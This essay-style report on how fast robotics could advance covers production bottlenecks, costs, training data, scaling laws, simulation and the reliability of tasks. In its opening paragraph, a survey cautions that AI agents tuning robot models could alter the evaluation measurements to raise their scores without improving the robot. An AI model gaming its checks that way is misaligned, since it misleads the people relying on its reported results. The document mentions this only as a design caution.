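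Agents have also begun to work on robot foundation models. The agents in *SEAR* (2026) collect recordings, use them to tune Physical Intelligence's π0.5, evaluate the result and choose the next experiment. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of such systems, recommends letting agents change the training method but not the measurements used to evaluate it. Otherwise an agent could raise its score without improving the robot.

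### Work that runs at physical speed

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In a hypothetical ten-year project to develop a robot hand, thinking and programming take seven years and physical work takes three. If AI does the thinking and programming 20 times faster, the project takes about 3.4 years. Even infinitely fast AI would only bring it down to three. If physical work took up only one of the original ten years, the same 20-times speedup would shorten the project to about a year and a half. Once AI is fast, the completion date depends mainly on how much physical work remains, which is a question about engineering rather than intelligence.

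| Work | What sets its pace | How AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Control software and simulation code | Thinking and computing | Do nearly all of it |
| Chip and motor design | Thinking, then making and testing samples | Need fewer samples |
| Wear tests | Number of movements | Choose better designs, run more tests at once |
| Factories | Construction and setting up machines | Plan better, work around the clock |
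| Mines | Exploration, permits and digging | Start many at once |
| Safety trials | Hours of use near people | Combine results from larger fleets |

Physical work can often go faster than it does now. A test rig that closed a robot hand every second could put it through four years' worth of movements in five months. Such a test can miss damage that comes with age, such as hardened rubber, and it can overheat the motors. Companies can also expand mining faster by starting several mines at the same time, even if each takes years to open, but they have to commit the money long before they know how many robots anyone will buy.

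### Gears, motors and batteries

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd argues that robot production could grow quickly by converting car factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each is 135 billion kg of machinery. If half of that capacity could go into 80 kg robots, it would produce more than 800 million a year. Todd thinks the conversion might take less than five years, because car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War.

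Weight is a crude measure, because a robot has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. One reader of Todd's essay objected that production is usually held up by parts, each of which depends on several layers of suppliers, and rarely by factories. That reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many humanoid robots the current supply of parts could support. The tightest limit they found is on precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, so current supply would be enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry bought any. Torque sensors would run out at 1.25 million humanoids and servo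 motors at about 4.5 million.

These limits depend on how dexterous the robots are. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and designs like that could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would lower the ceiling to below 170,000 robots a year. If Brooks is right that most manual jobs need something close to a human hand, robots will be harder to mass-produce as well as to train. But Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers, and reducers are easier to make than chips. They don't need a clean room, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding.

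Batteries look like less of a problem than some of Todd's readers feared. In *how quickly could robots scale up*, the LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, Todd passes on a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. But a robot that draws 0.3 kilowatts, Todd's figure, needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours for an eight-hour shift. A billion of them would need 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, slightly more than the 2 billion that Denain and Rivière say the world makes in a year. Battery output would have to roughly double to supply both robots and existing customers.

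Building factories also takes time. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new one takes 6 to 9 months in China if cost doesn't matter, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing Western factory can be faster. Ford refitted a plant in Louisville for electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, though that plant still makes vehicles. Wartime production grew impressively, but it doesn't support the fastest forecasts. Annual growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, while synthetic rubber production took four years to grow from almost nothing.

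They imagine demand for capable humanoids taking off at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Even from 10 million, growth at the pace of wartime fighter plane production would take another four and a half years to reach the billion Todd describes.

Supporters of the AI view can fairly call this a slow case, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run everything and that robots don't help build robots. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. One commenter on LessWrong expects a billion robots a year within about a year of such AI. Both figures are guesses that aren't based on a model of suppliers.

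Humanoid production is small but growing fast. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They doubt the trend will last, because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Two research firms counted 19,100 and 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put the figure at more than 40,000 for China alone, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). At the current pace, a twofold difference equals only six months of growth, so it matters little to a forecast for the 2030s.

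### Cheap robots and expensive repairs

Robots also have to be cheap enough to replace workers. Todd starts from $100,000 per humanoid and assumes that the cost falls 20% with every doubling of production, as it did for solar panels. After ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, the cost is

$$\$100{,}000 \times 0.8^{10} \approx \$10{,}700$$

Some prices are already close to that. In June 2026, the Chinese maker UBTECH launched a line of humanoids starting at 119,800 yuan, or about $18,000, according to 钛媒体's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？*. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives a first-half revenue for AgiBot that works out to at most about $31,000 for each of the 9,700 humanoids it shipped. But these robots can't yet do most manual jobs. One online commenter described UBTECH's as a chat companion. A machine that could replace a mechanic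 might cost far more.

If a $10,000 robot worked around the clock for three years, its purchase price would come to about 40 cents an hour. Todd adds roughly the same again for maintenance, 3 cents for electricity and, once computing has been getting cheaper for a few years, almost nothing for the AI. A commenter on *how quickly could robots scale up* thought the maintenance figure was far too low, arguing that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and need some 22 times the usual upkeep, or more than twice its purchase price every year. If the robot needed upkeep at that rate, it would cost about $3 an hour instead of 80 cents. That is still much less than a worker costs in a rich country, so the objection barely weakens the economic case.

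Frequent breakdowns would slow the expansion, because until robots can repair one another, a billion of them would need a huge number of human technicians. Lee argues that a humanoid whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth having at any likely price, and that reliability is hard to predict from early progress. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose simple delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't, even though no obvious technical breakthrough is missing.

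Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run the factories. Workers have never written down much of what they know about making chips, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on those jobs, and that a capable enough system could relearn the rest by trial and error. However, each trial in a chip factory takes as long as the machines need to run it.

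Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra wants graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. Lee would forecast earlier dates if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids grew quickly, even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them to turn.

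## Whether robots can get enough training data, real or simulated

Language models learned from text that people had already put online. Nobody had kept a similar archive of how hands and robots move, so robot developers have to make their own training data. How far that can take them is a crux, a question whose answer would change which view a person holds. If the main shortage is hours of recordings, companies with enough money can speed up progress by paying for more. More hours will help much less if the problem is what the recordings leave out or what simulators get wrong. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate in May 2025 among six leading roboticists over whether "data will solve robotics and automation".

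### Goldberg's 100,000 years

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg's *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). Goldberg compared the time a person would need to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, about 100,000 years, with the length of the largest robot dataset reported at the time, about one year. Companies had collected that dataset in slightly less than a year by using many robots at once. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset as large as a chatbot's would take about 100,000 years.

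Text alone gives nearly the same answer. Stanford University puts the training data of Meta's Llama model at 15 trillion tokens, or word pieces. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to the blog post *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026), so that is about 11 trillion words. At 238 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed, the reading time is

$$\frac{11 \times 10^{12}}{238 \times 60} \approx 770 \text{ million hours} \approx 88{,}000 \text{ years}$$

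The wait depends on how many robots are recording and for how many hours. A thousand teleoperated robots working 2,000 hours a year each would log 2 million hours a year and need about 385 years. If 100,000 robots worked 20 hours a day, they would log 730 million hours a year and finish in about one year. The 100,000 years therefore measure how much data has to be collected, and Goldberg doesn't treat them as a forecast of when robots will have it. He expects models trained on data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that it would not happen within two, five or even ten years.

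Factories could soon build 100,000 robots, but few customers will pay for robots that can't yet do useful work in varied places, and the robots won't learn to do that work without varied data. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering, with its explicit models of geometry and physics, to make robots good enough to sell for one job. They can then collect data while they earn money.

The size of the gap also depends on the language model chosen for comparison. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that the biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, so an updated gap would be even larger. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only about 300 billion tokens, which would take about 16 million hours, or 1,800 years, to read. For someone who thinks robotics needs its equivalent of GPT-3 before its equivalent of a modern chatbot, the relevant gap is about 50 times smaller than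 Goldberg's.

### An hour of reading and an hour of work

Goldberg counts an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot work, but there is no good reason to think they are equal. A sentence about a cup that fell and shattered conveys gravity, impact and the brittleness of glass in a few words, while ten seconds of grasping, filmed at 30 frames a second, produces 300 nearly identical images. By this reasoning, an hour of robot data teaches a model less than an hour of text.

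Other differences make the gap smaller. A robot that folds towels doesn't need data on subjects like tax law or French, which make up much of a language model's training text. Robot developers also usually start from a pretrained model, so they need the recordings only to train it to move.

The roboticist Chris Paxton made a rival calculation in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. He counted each frame of robot video as one useful token, at ten frames a second, because neighbouring frames are so alike. At that rate, matching the 2 trillion tokens used for Llama 2 would take about 6,300 years of continuous recording. He raised this to 70,000 robot-years to allow for wasted time. He then divided by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for video of people, and got 0.7 years.

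That division underestimates the wait. If every robot-year comes with ten years of simulation and ten years of video, the total is 21 years of data instead of 100, and the wait is 3.3 years instead of 0.7. This is still sooner than most forecasts for capable robots.

Paxton acknowledges a more serious weakness, which is that it may be wrong to add the three kinds of data together. If the hard part of handling objects is the contact between gripper and object, simulation and video might contribute little. Without them, 1,000 robots would need 70 years to collect enough data. Two forecasters could accept all his other assumptions and still get 3 years or 70, depending on whether they think simulation and video can replace robot data.

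### What each kind of recording costs and leaves out

| Source | Largest volumes so far | Reported cost per hour | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robots | Tens of thousands of hours | Roughly $110 to $500 | Natural speed, and usually the feel of the object |
| Hand-held grippers and wearable devices | More than 500,000 hours | 100 to 300 yuan ($15 to $45) | The robot's own joints and motors |
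| First-person video of people | 1 million hours | About 100 yuan ($15) to film, 500 to 700 ($75 to $105) to prepare | Force and touch |
| Robots at work | About 190,000 hours at Ambi Robotics | Customers pay for the work | Variety |

Teleoperation gives a model movements it can copy directly, but each operator needs a robot and produces only one hour of data per hour of work. Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its first foundation model. Paxton thinks running a fleet of 1,000 robots for a year, on suitably varied work, would cost about a billion dollars. That comes to $500 per robot-hour if each robot works 2,000 hours, and about $114 if they all run continuously.

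People can record training data without a robot by doing ordinary jobs with a hand-held gripper that is like a robot's and has a camera attached. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the electronics company Xiaomi reports more than 100,000 hours of such recordings from homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoor places. Another AI model wrote descriptions of all of them in about two weeks. The robot still has to learn to use its own arms, so Xiaomi added about 10,000 hours of other data, mostly from real robots.

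The startup Generalist has gone furthest with this approach. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, with over 10,000 more added each week. By April 2026 the total had passed half a million hours. The company said that robotics was "no longer limited by data". But at 10,000 hours a week, it would need almost 1,500 years to reach 770 million hours.

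Video of people is the fastest-growing kind of robot training data. A sewing worker in a Chinese garment factory gets an extra 10 yuan ($1.50) an hour for wearing a head camera (易, 2026, *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*). The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years from up to 600,000 people, which is less than 17 hours each if all of them take part. Volunteers whom Figure pays to film their chores have uploaded 37.5 million clips. A startup that hires gig workers to film physical work says its customers include three frontier AI labs (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

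In November 2026 Nvidia released 100,000 hours of human motion data from a collection of a million hours (O’Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (Paxton, 2026) describes another 100,000 hours that the company Lightwheel published in September. Nvidia's full collection lasts 114 years, over a hundred times as long as the robot dataset Goldberg had in mind a year earlier. He wouldn't consider the two equivalent, because he wanted video paired with a robot's motor commands. He also considered video unreliable because software can't recover exact finger positions from flat images. Nvidia's recordings include head and hand tracking, which reduces that problem, but they still contain no measurements of torque or touch.

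Preparing an hour of footage for training costs five to seven times as much as shooting it, according to an industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). At a total of 600 to 800 yuan an hour, 770 million hours would cost about $70 billion to $90 billion. A startup could not afford that, but the largest technology companies spend comparable sums on data centres.

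A Chinese securities firm expects spending on first-person data to reach 102.8 billion yuan a year by 2030, according to 易. At the same prices, that would pay for 130 to 170 million hours annually and fill Goldberg's gap in about five years. The forecast is shaky because nobody has reliable figures for today's market, but it still shows that companies could collect enough hours during the 2030s without anything extraordinary happening. It is less clear whether those hours would be useful, because the thousandth hour of the same task adds little.

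Data from working robots is also repetitive. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of recordings in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. These recordings include real failures, which staged demonstrations often lack, but they show parcel sorting and would be of little use to a company that wants its robots to wash dishes. Most factory robots produce even less useful data, since they repeat one programmed movement and their owners save almost none of the data.

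### Scaling laws for robots

A *scaling law* is a formula that links the amount of training data, or the size of a model, to how well the model performs. AI companies used such laws to predict how well a larger language model would perform before paying to train it. A reliable law for robots would let forecasters estimate how many hours of data robots need to reach a given level of performance, and from that, when they might reach it.

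Most of the laws published so far predict a robot model's error, not its success. Generalist uses the form

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of pretraining data and $L$ is the gap between the movements the model predicts and the ones a person made, measured on recordings not used in training. $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are numbers fitted to the results, and a larger $\alpha$ means extra data reduces $L$ more.

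Several teams have found similarly smooth curves. *EgoScale* (2026) covers 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video, and its formula fits the results almost perfectly. *IronMind* (2026) covers 250 to 10,000 hours, and its error was still falling at 10,000. The gains can be small, though. Forty times as much data reduced IronMind's error in how far to open the fingers from about 20 mm to 16 mm.

Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot completes its task. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does not use prediction error as its main measure because it did not reliably track success. A robot can follow a demonstration closely for nine seconds and then knock over the glass. In the EgoScale experiments, success on real robots rose with the hours of video, but the team also trained on matched demonstrations by people and robots, so video alone didn't produce the result.

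*UniWAM* (2026) found that adding human video began to help only when the training data reached about 1,000 hours, and helped more after that. A laboratory running a smaller experiment, with 500 hours of data, could have wrongly concluded that such video was useless.

Two companies measured success directly, on real robots. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, covers 100 tasks with scenes and objects that were not in the training data. Xiaomi tested its model on four chores, such as tidying shoes and packing a bag, that the model had practised in other rooms.

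| Test | Hours of pretraining data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, 100 tasks without extra tuning | 300; 1,200; 5,000; 30,000 | 17.1%; 22.6%; 27.3%; 44.1% |
| Xiaomi, four familiar chores in new rooms | 0; 2,500; 10,000; 20,000 | 26%; 53%; 69%; 75% |

These results are good evidence that more data makes robots more capable, but weak evidence about when robots will be good enough, because the answer depends on which curve a forecaster fits to them. Suppose the goal is a 90% success rate on AgiBot's tasks. If success rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in data, a line through AgiBot's first and last results reaches 90% at about 75 million hours of data. A line through its last two results reaches 90% at 4 million hours, less than JD.com plans to collect. But if each tenfold increase removes a fixed share of the remaining failures, as a power law implies,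 the first and last results give 16 trillion hours, some 20,000 times Goldberg's total. AgiBot also didn't hold computing power constant, so extra data may not explain the whole gain.

Xiaomi's numbers fit a power law better. Eight times the data reduced failures from 47% to 25%, which means that each doubling removed about a fifth of those that remained:

$$F(D) \approx 25\% \times \left(\frac{D}{20{,}000 \text{ hours}}\right)^{-0.3}$$

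On this curve, success would reach 90% at about 400,000 hours of data, which several companies already have, but 99% only at about 800 million hours. The second number is close to Goldberg's figure by coincidence, and a curve based on four chores is unreliable that far beyond its data. Its shape is still informative, since the last few points of reliability require far more data than all the earlier ones.

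However, developers don't have to rely on broad data to gain those last points. Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model averaged 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, after about one hour of robot data for each task. The company's previous model averaged 64% on them, and a version without pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1 trained on roughly twice as much data as its predecessor but also used new methods, including practice by trial and error, so the improvement is weak evidence for or against any scaling law. Generalist also says that some tasks it tried fell short of 99%.

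Robots need less and less task-specific data to learn a new task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that attempts a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. It succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening zips and jars, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. This is a better reply to Goldberg than any count of hours, because only the developer has to find the half a million hours of data, and a customer with a new job for a robot cares about the five minutes.

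The experiments also provide direct evidence that larger robot models perform better, which had been scarce in the argument that robotics will progress as language models did. Xiaomi's success rate rose from 61% to 75% to 79% as its model grew from 2.6 billion to 5.1 billion to 10.5 billion parameters. Generalist found that models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as training data increased, while models with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Xiaomi nevertheless considers data a tighter limit than model size at present.

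AgiBot's results make it less likely that every type of robot will need its own enormous dataset, as one reader of Paxton's essay worried. One of AgiBot's two robots supplied under 2% of the training data, yet its success rate rose from 13.4% to 31.1% as the whole dataset grew.

### Data and precision

Precise tasks need much more data than rough ones. Xu and colleagues had a simulated arm put a square peg into a square hole, and varied the clearance between them. Halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations when the clearance was 10 mm, and about 38 times as many when it was 4 mm.

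The team also fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations $N$ needed to reach a given success rate at precision $P$:

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

As $P$ approaches the limit $c$, the required number of demonstrations grows without bound. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 mm, and more data would not help below that. Adding a camera to the robot's wrist lowered the limit, as did using demonstrations from a more capable expert.

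The formula comes from three simulated tasks and one learning method, and by factory standards even 4 mm is a very loose fit. If it holds more widely, both sides are partly right. Companies could get robots to tidy rooms by paying for more training data, but robots that plug in small connectors would also need better sensors, as people who stress the lack of touch data would expect.

### What simulators get wrong at contact

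An hour of simulated data costs much less than an hour of any kind of recorded data. One computer can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, faster than real time, and nobody has to reset the scene when a robot drops something. The simulator advances in steps of about a thousandth of a second. At each step it adds up the forces on every object and calculates where each one moves next.

This works very well for an arm moving through empty air, because its manufacturer knows the length and weight of every part. When the arm touches something, the simulator has to replace complicated physics with simple rules. It usually treats solid objects as perfectly rigid. Many simulators let them sink slightly into each other and then push them apart, as if a stiff spring sat between them. For friction, the standard rule is

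$$F_{\text{sideways}} \le \mu F_{\text{press}}$$

Two surfaces stick together until the sideways force exceeds a constant $\mu$ times the force pressing them together, and then they slide. That one number has to account for texture, dust, grease and moisture. Soft objects are even harder to simulate. A simulator might represent cloth as a grid of points joined by springs, and a sponge as many small blocks that can each deform. A finer grid is more realistic but slower, and any grid needs a measurement of the real material to get the stiffness right.

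Small errors in these rules can become large ones because contact has thresholds. If the simulator sets $\mu$ at 0.5, two fingers can hold the 300-gram glass discussed earlier by pressing with 2.9 newtons each, and a robot might learn to press with 3.2 to be safe. If the true value is 0.4, each finger needs 3.7 newtons, so a robot that never drops the glass in simulation would drop it every time in reality because $\mu$ was off by 0.1.

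Errors in position work the same way. With a stiff arm of the kind described earlier, reaching 1 mm too far adds 10 newtons of force, over three times what is needed to hold the glass. Goldberg makes the same point about errors of less than a millimetre, and also notes that friction keeps changing because surfaces vary at a microscopic scale. Mistakes also compound, because a glass that slips a little ends up at an angle the robot has never practised with, so its next movement is likely to be worse.

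### Randomising the simulator

Developers can't measure every surface, so many of them vary the simulator's settings on purpose. This is *domain randomisation*. In each practice run the software picks new values for friction, weight, size, delay, lighting and so on, and the robot has to learn behaviour that works across all of them:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi_\theta, \xi)\right]$$

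Here $\xi$ is one set of settings, $p(\xi)$ is the range they come from, and $J$ measures how well the robot's policy $\pi_\theta$ does under them. If the range is wide enough, the real world is one of the variations it covers.

For the glass, the software might vary $\mu$ between 0.3 and 0.7. The robot would learn to press with at least 4.9 newtons, enough for the slipperiest case, and so would hold the real glass. But it would drop a wet glass whose $\mu$ is 0.2, because that is outside the range, and it would crush a paper cup that buckles at 4 newtons. Randomising therefore makes the robot more cautious but less accurate, which fails when the force needed to hold an object is close to the force that crushes it. It also can't make up for physics that the simulator leaves out, such as a sticky label that peels off under the fingers.

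A policy with a memory can do better, because it can adjust its actions based on how an object has responded. OpenAI showed this in 2019, when it trained a neural network entirely in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube with a humanlike robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the network controlled only the fingers that turned them. Whenever the network performed well, the training software widened the range of simulated cube sizes, friction and other settings.

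The robot hand trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, or 13% of Goldberg's 100,000 years, to learn a single toy puzzle. In the real world, it solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest scrambles, which need 26. The result is still impressive, because many earlier researchers had doubted that such a skill would transfer from simulation to a real hand at all. It also shows that a year of simulated experience is worth much less than a year of real experience.

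Randomising the images in robot training data is easier than randomising the physics. *Mind to Hand* (2025) tested models on images with altered lighting and viewpoints, and those trained only on the original images did poorly. A developer can alter the lighting in a recording with simple software, but has no similarly simple way to work out from the recording how slippery an object was.

### Simulation in 2025 and 2026

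Success in simulation is still weak evidence of success in reality. Two of the three AI systems that learned to push a T-shaped block in simulation failed on real robots, even though pushing a block across a table is one of the simplest tasks involving physical contact.

Scores on simulated benchmarks don't settle this question. Xiaomi's model succeeded 57.4% of the time on one set of simulated kitchen tasks, 13.9% on another benchmark, and 75% in real rooms. The tasks differed, so these rates don't show that reality is easier. To measure the sim-to-real gap, a developer has to run one policy on the same task in simulation and in the real world, with enough trials to tell the two success rates apart.

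Developers have recently used simulation more to expand real data than to replace it. Paxton describes an Nvidia experiment that turned ten real demonstrations of a task into about 1,000 simulated ones. Nvidia has also used video-generating models to create new robot recordings. The company says this let it develop one version of GR00T in 36 hours, without months of manual data collection. Generated video looks convincing, but it contains no more information about force than the video used to train the model.

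Generalist recorded a demonstration in a simulator, showed it to its GEN-1.5 model, and had a real robot carry out the task. The simulator was used only to show the model what to do. The model had never trained on simulated data, so everything it had learned about contact came from real recordings. Generalist gives no success rate for this test. If the method works widely, a simulator's errors about friction would matter much less.

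### Why walking transfers better

Robots that walk, run or do backflips often learn in simulation and then work in reality. Goldberg accepts this but still calls simulation notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Walking is easier to simulate because a robot's contacts are nearly all between its feet, which its maker can measure, and ground that is usually hard. The heaviest thing it has to control is its own body, whose weight is specified precisely in the simulator.

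Walking, like navigation, tolerates small errors. Developers can cover most of the conditions a walking robot will meet by varying the slope and grip of the ground and adding occasional pushes. But a robot hand has to handle a new object every few seconds, each with its own weight, shape, softness and surface.

Lifting boxes with suction cups is closer to walking, so simulation should help first with stiff objects and loose tolerances, and last with cloth, cables, food and tight fits. A forecaster who expects simulation to supply the missing training data should predict that robots will work in warehouses sooner than in kitchens.

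### Results that would move each side

Xiaomi has more than 100,000 hours of recordings but has measured the effect of data only up to about 20,000 hours. It could now test whether the trend continues beyond that. If it does, a model trained on 100,000 hours should succeed at the same four chores about 85% of the time. A result near 78% would suggest that the gains from more data are running out, and people who expect robots to improve with data as language models did should then forecast later dates.

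A larger test will come around 2028, if JD.com collects its 10 million hours of recordings on schedule. If robots' success on a fixed list of delicate tasks, chosen by outsiders, keeps rising as datasets grow from 1 million to 10 million hours, sceptics should move their forecast dates earlier. If prediction error keeps falling while success stays flat, that would count against the optimists, because the models would be getting better at imitating the recordings but not at doing the work.

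Strong evidence for simulation would be a robot that trained only in simulation to handle wet glasses, zips and loose cloth, and then succeeded with real ones at a rate within a few percentage points of its simulated rate. Goldberg calls accurate simulation of handling a "Grand Challenge", so this result would remove one of his main reasons for expecting a long wait. It would also strengthen the case that advanced AI will speed up robotics, because AI systems would depend less on trials with real robots.

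## From demonstrations to reliable work

Forecasters disagree about how close a task is to being useful once a robot has done it on camera. When a robot succeeds 90% of the time, some think it is nearly finished because they expect developers to remove the remaining failures about as fast as the earlier ones. Others think the work has barely started because they expect those last failures to take most of the time and money. People who agree about training data can still disagree about this, so it is a separate crux.

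### Fourteen tasks and five grades

Epoch AI's 2026 review covers 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. The researchers picked tasks that matter economically, use skills that other jobs need, and have enough evidence behind them to judge. For each task they took whichever robot did best, whatever its shape, and looked at its reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They left out robots that follow a script or that a person steers, which excludes most industrial robots now in use. They then gave each task one of five grades:

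- *Early research stage*: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- *Significant limits in lab*: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- *Validated in lab*: robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled surroundings.
- *Pilot deployment*: robots do the work for real, in a limited area or role.
- *Production deployment*: robots do the work commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

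| Task | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks and a person drives the screws |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Single dishes, such as an omelette or a sandwich |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Plugs fitted only into ports that are easy to reach |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits | Keys and earphones, typically 3 to 5 times slower than a person |
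| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills, and water on the leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Different robots do different parts |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | No robot has closed the bag |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | 95% over one hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
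| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in new homes, often not at the first try |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Self-driving wheelchairs at Narita Airport |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Paying customers in small zones |
| Pick and place varied items | Production | Over 99% in warehouses |
| Navigate underwater | Production | Several years of commercial inspections |

Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only one has left the laboratory. But the grades depend heavily on how broadly Epoch AI defined each task. To pass the cooking test, a robot must make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Chefs, including one with two Michelin stars, already use a pair of robot arms called Zippy to cook meat that people have cut and prepared. If the task were "cook prepared meat", cooking would probably rate as a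 pilot. People who agree on what Zippy does can therefore still disagree about whether robots can cook.

Laundry has the same problem. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed a quality check. Epoch AI still grades laundry as a laboratory skill because nobody has deployed a robot that folds the full range of ordinary clothes. Gobano's robot worked an 18-hour shift in late 2026, but that doesn't change the grade because it folded only towels.

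One later result probably justifies a higher grade. *Sereact's two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe* (Popa, 2026) reports that robots in live warehouses in Germany and Poland are now sorting clothes that customers returned to Zalando. This isn't quite Epoch AI's package task, but both involve soft, varied items. Epoch AI had kept the package task at "validated in lab" because it knew of no real deployment. The case for a higher tidying grade is weaker. A service called Gatsby has started selling robot cleaning at $150 a visit, which would count as a pilot if the robots work without people steering them.

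### Short repeated jobs and unfamiliar ones

Warehouse picking is the strongest case of reliable handling. Roboticists whom Epoch AI interviewed put its reliability above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. The Stretch fleet unloads about 800,000 boxes a week, according to Robotics & Automation News, so a 1% failure rate would leave people with 8,000 boxes a week to sort out, compared with 800 at 0.1%. Amazon's stowing arm, Vulcan, calls a person when it can't handle an item, so its failure rate largely determines how many people have to stand by.

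In DYNA's best-known test, a robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help. It succeeded 99.4% of the time, so it folded about five napkins badly. The job suits a robot because a bad fold has no effect on the next napkin.

Results are very different on a wider range of tasks, such as the 15 on Holson's list, sometimes called the "Robot Olympics", which includes using a key. Holson expected it to take years for robots to do them, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Epoch AI puts the company's average success rate on its Olympic tasks at about 52%.

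Both sides can use this result. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of the tasks and did not apply its methods for improving reliability, so 52% reflects a quick first attempt. Sceptics can reply that the robot learned to handle particular objects. In the videos of the key task, it held the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which led Epoch AI to suspect that the company had trained it on those same locks. A robot that has to learn each lock separately is far from being able to open doors in general, even if it eventually opens each one it has learned 99% of the time.

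Factories can tolerate that limitation. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Robots have great difficulty with such cables, but a factory can present the same connector in the same place all day.

### How errors build up over a long job

Cleaning up after dinner takes many actions in a row, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a job has $n$ steps and the robot succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the whole job goes right is

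$$P = p^n$$

A robot can succeed at nearly every action and still be too unreliable to do a whole chore. If a chore has 20 steps, a robot that is 95% reliable at each step finishes only 36% of jobs without a mistake. At 99% per step it finishes 82%, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. To finish 99% of jobs, it would need about 99.95% per step.

The calculation changes if the robot can notice a mistake and repair it. Suppose it catches and undoes a share $r$ of its errors, then tries the step again with the same chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability

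$$q = \frac{p}{1 - r(1-p)}$$

The table gives the chance of finishing all 20 steps.

| Success per attempt | No repairs | Repairs half its errors | Repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

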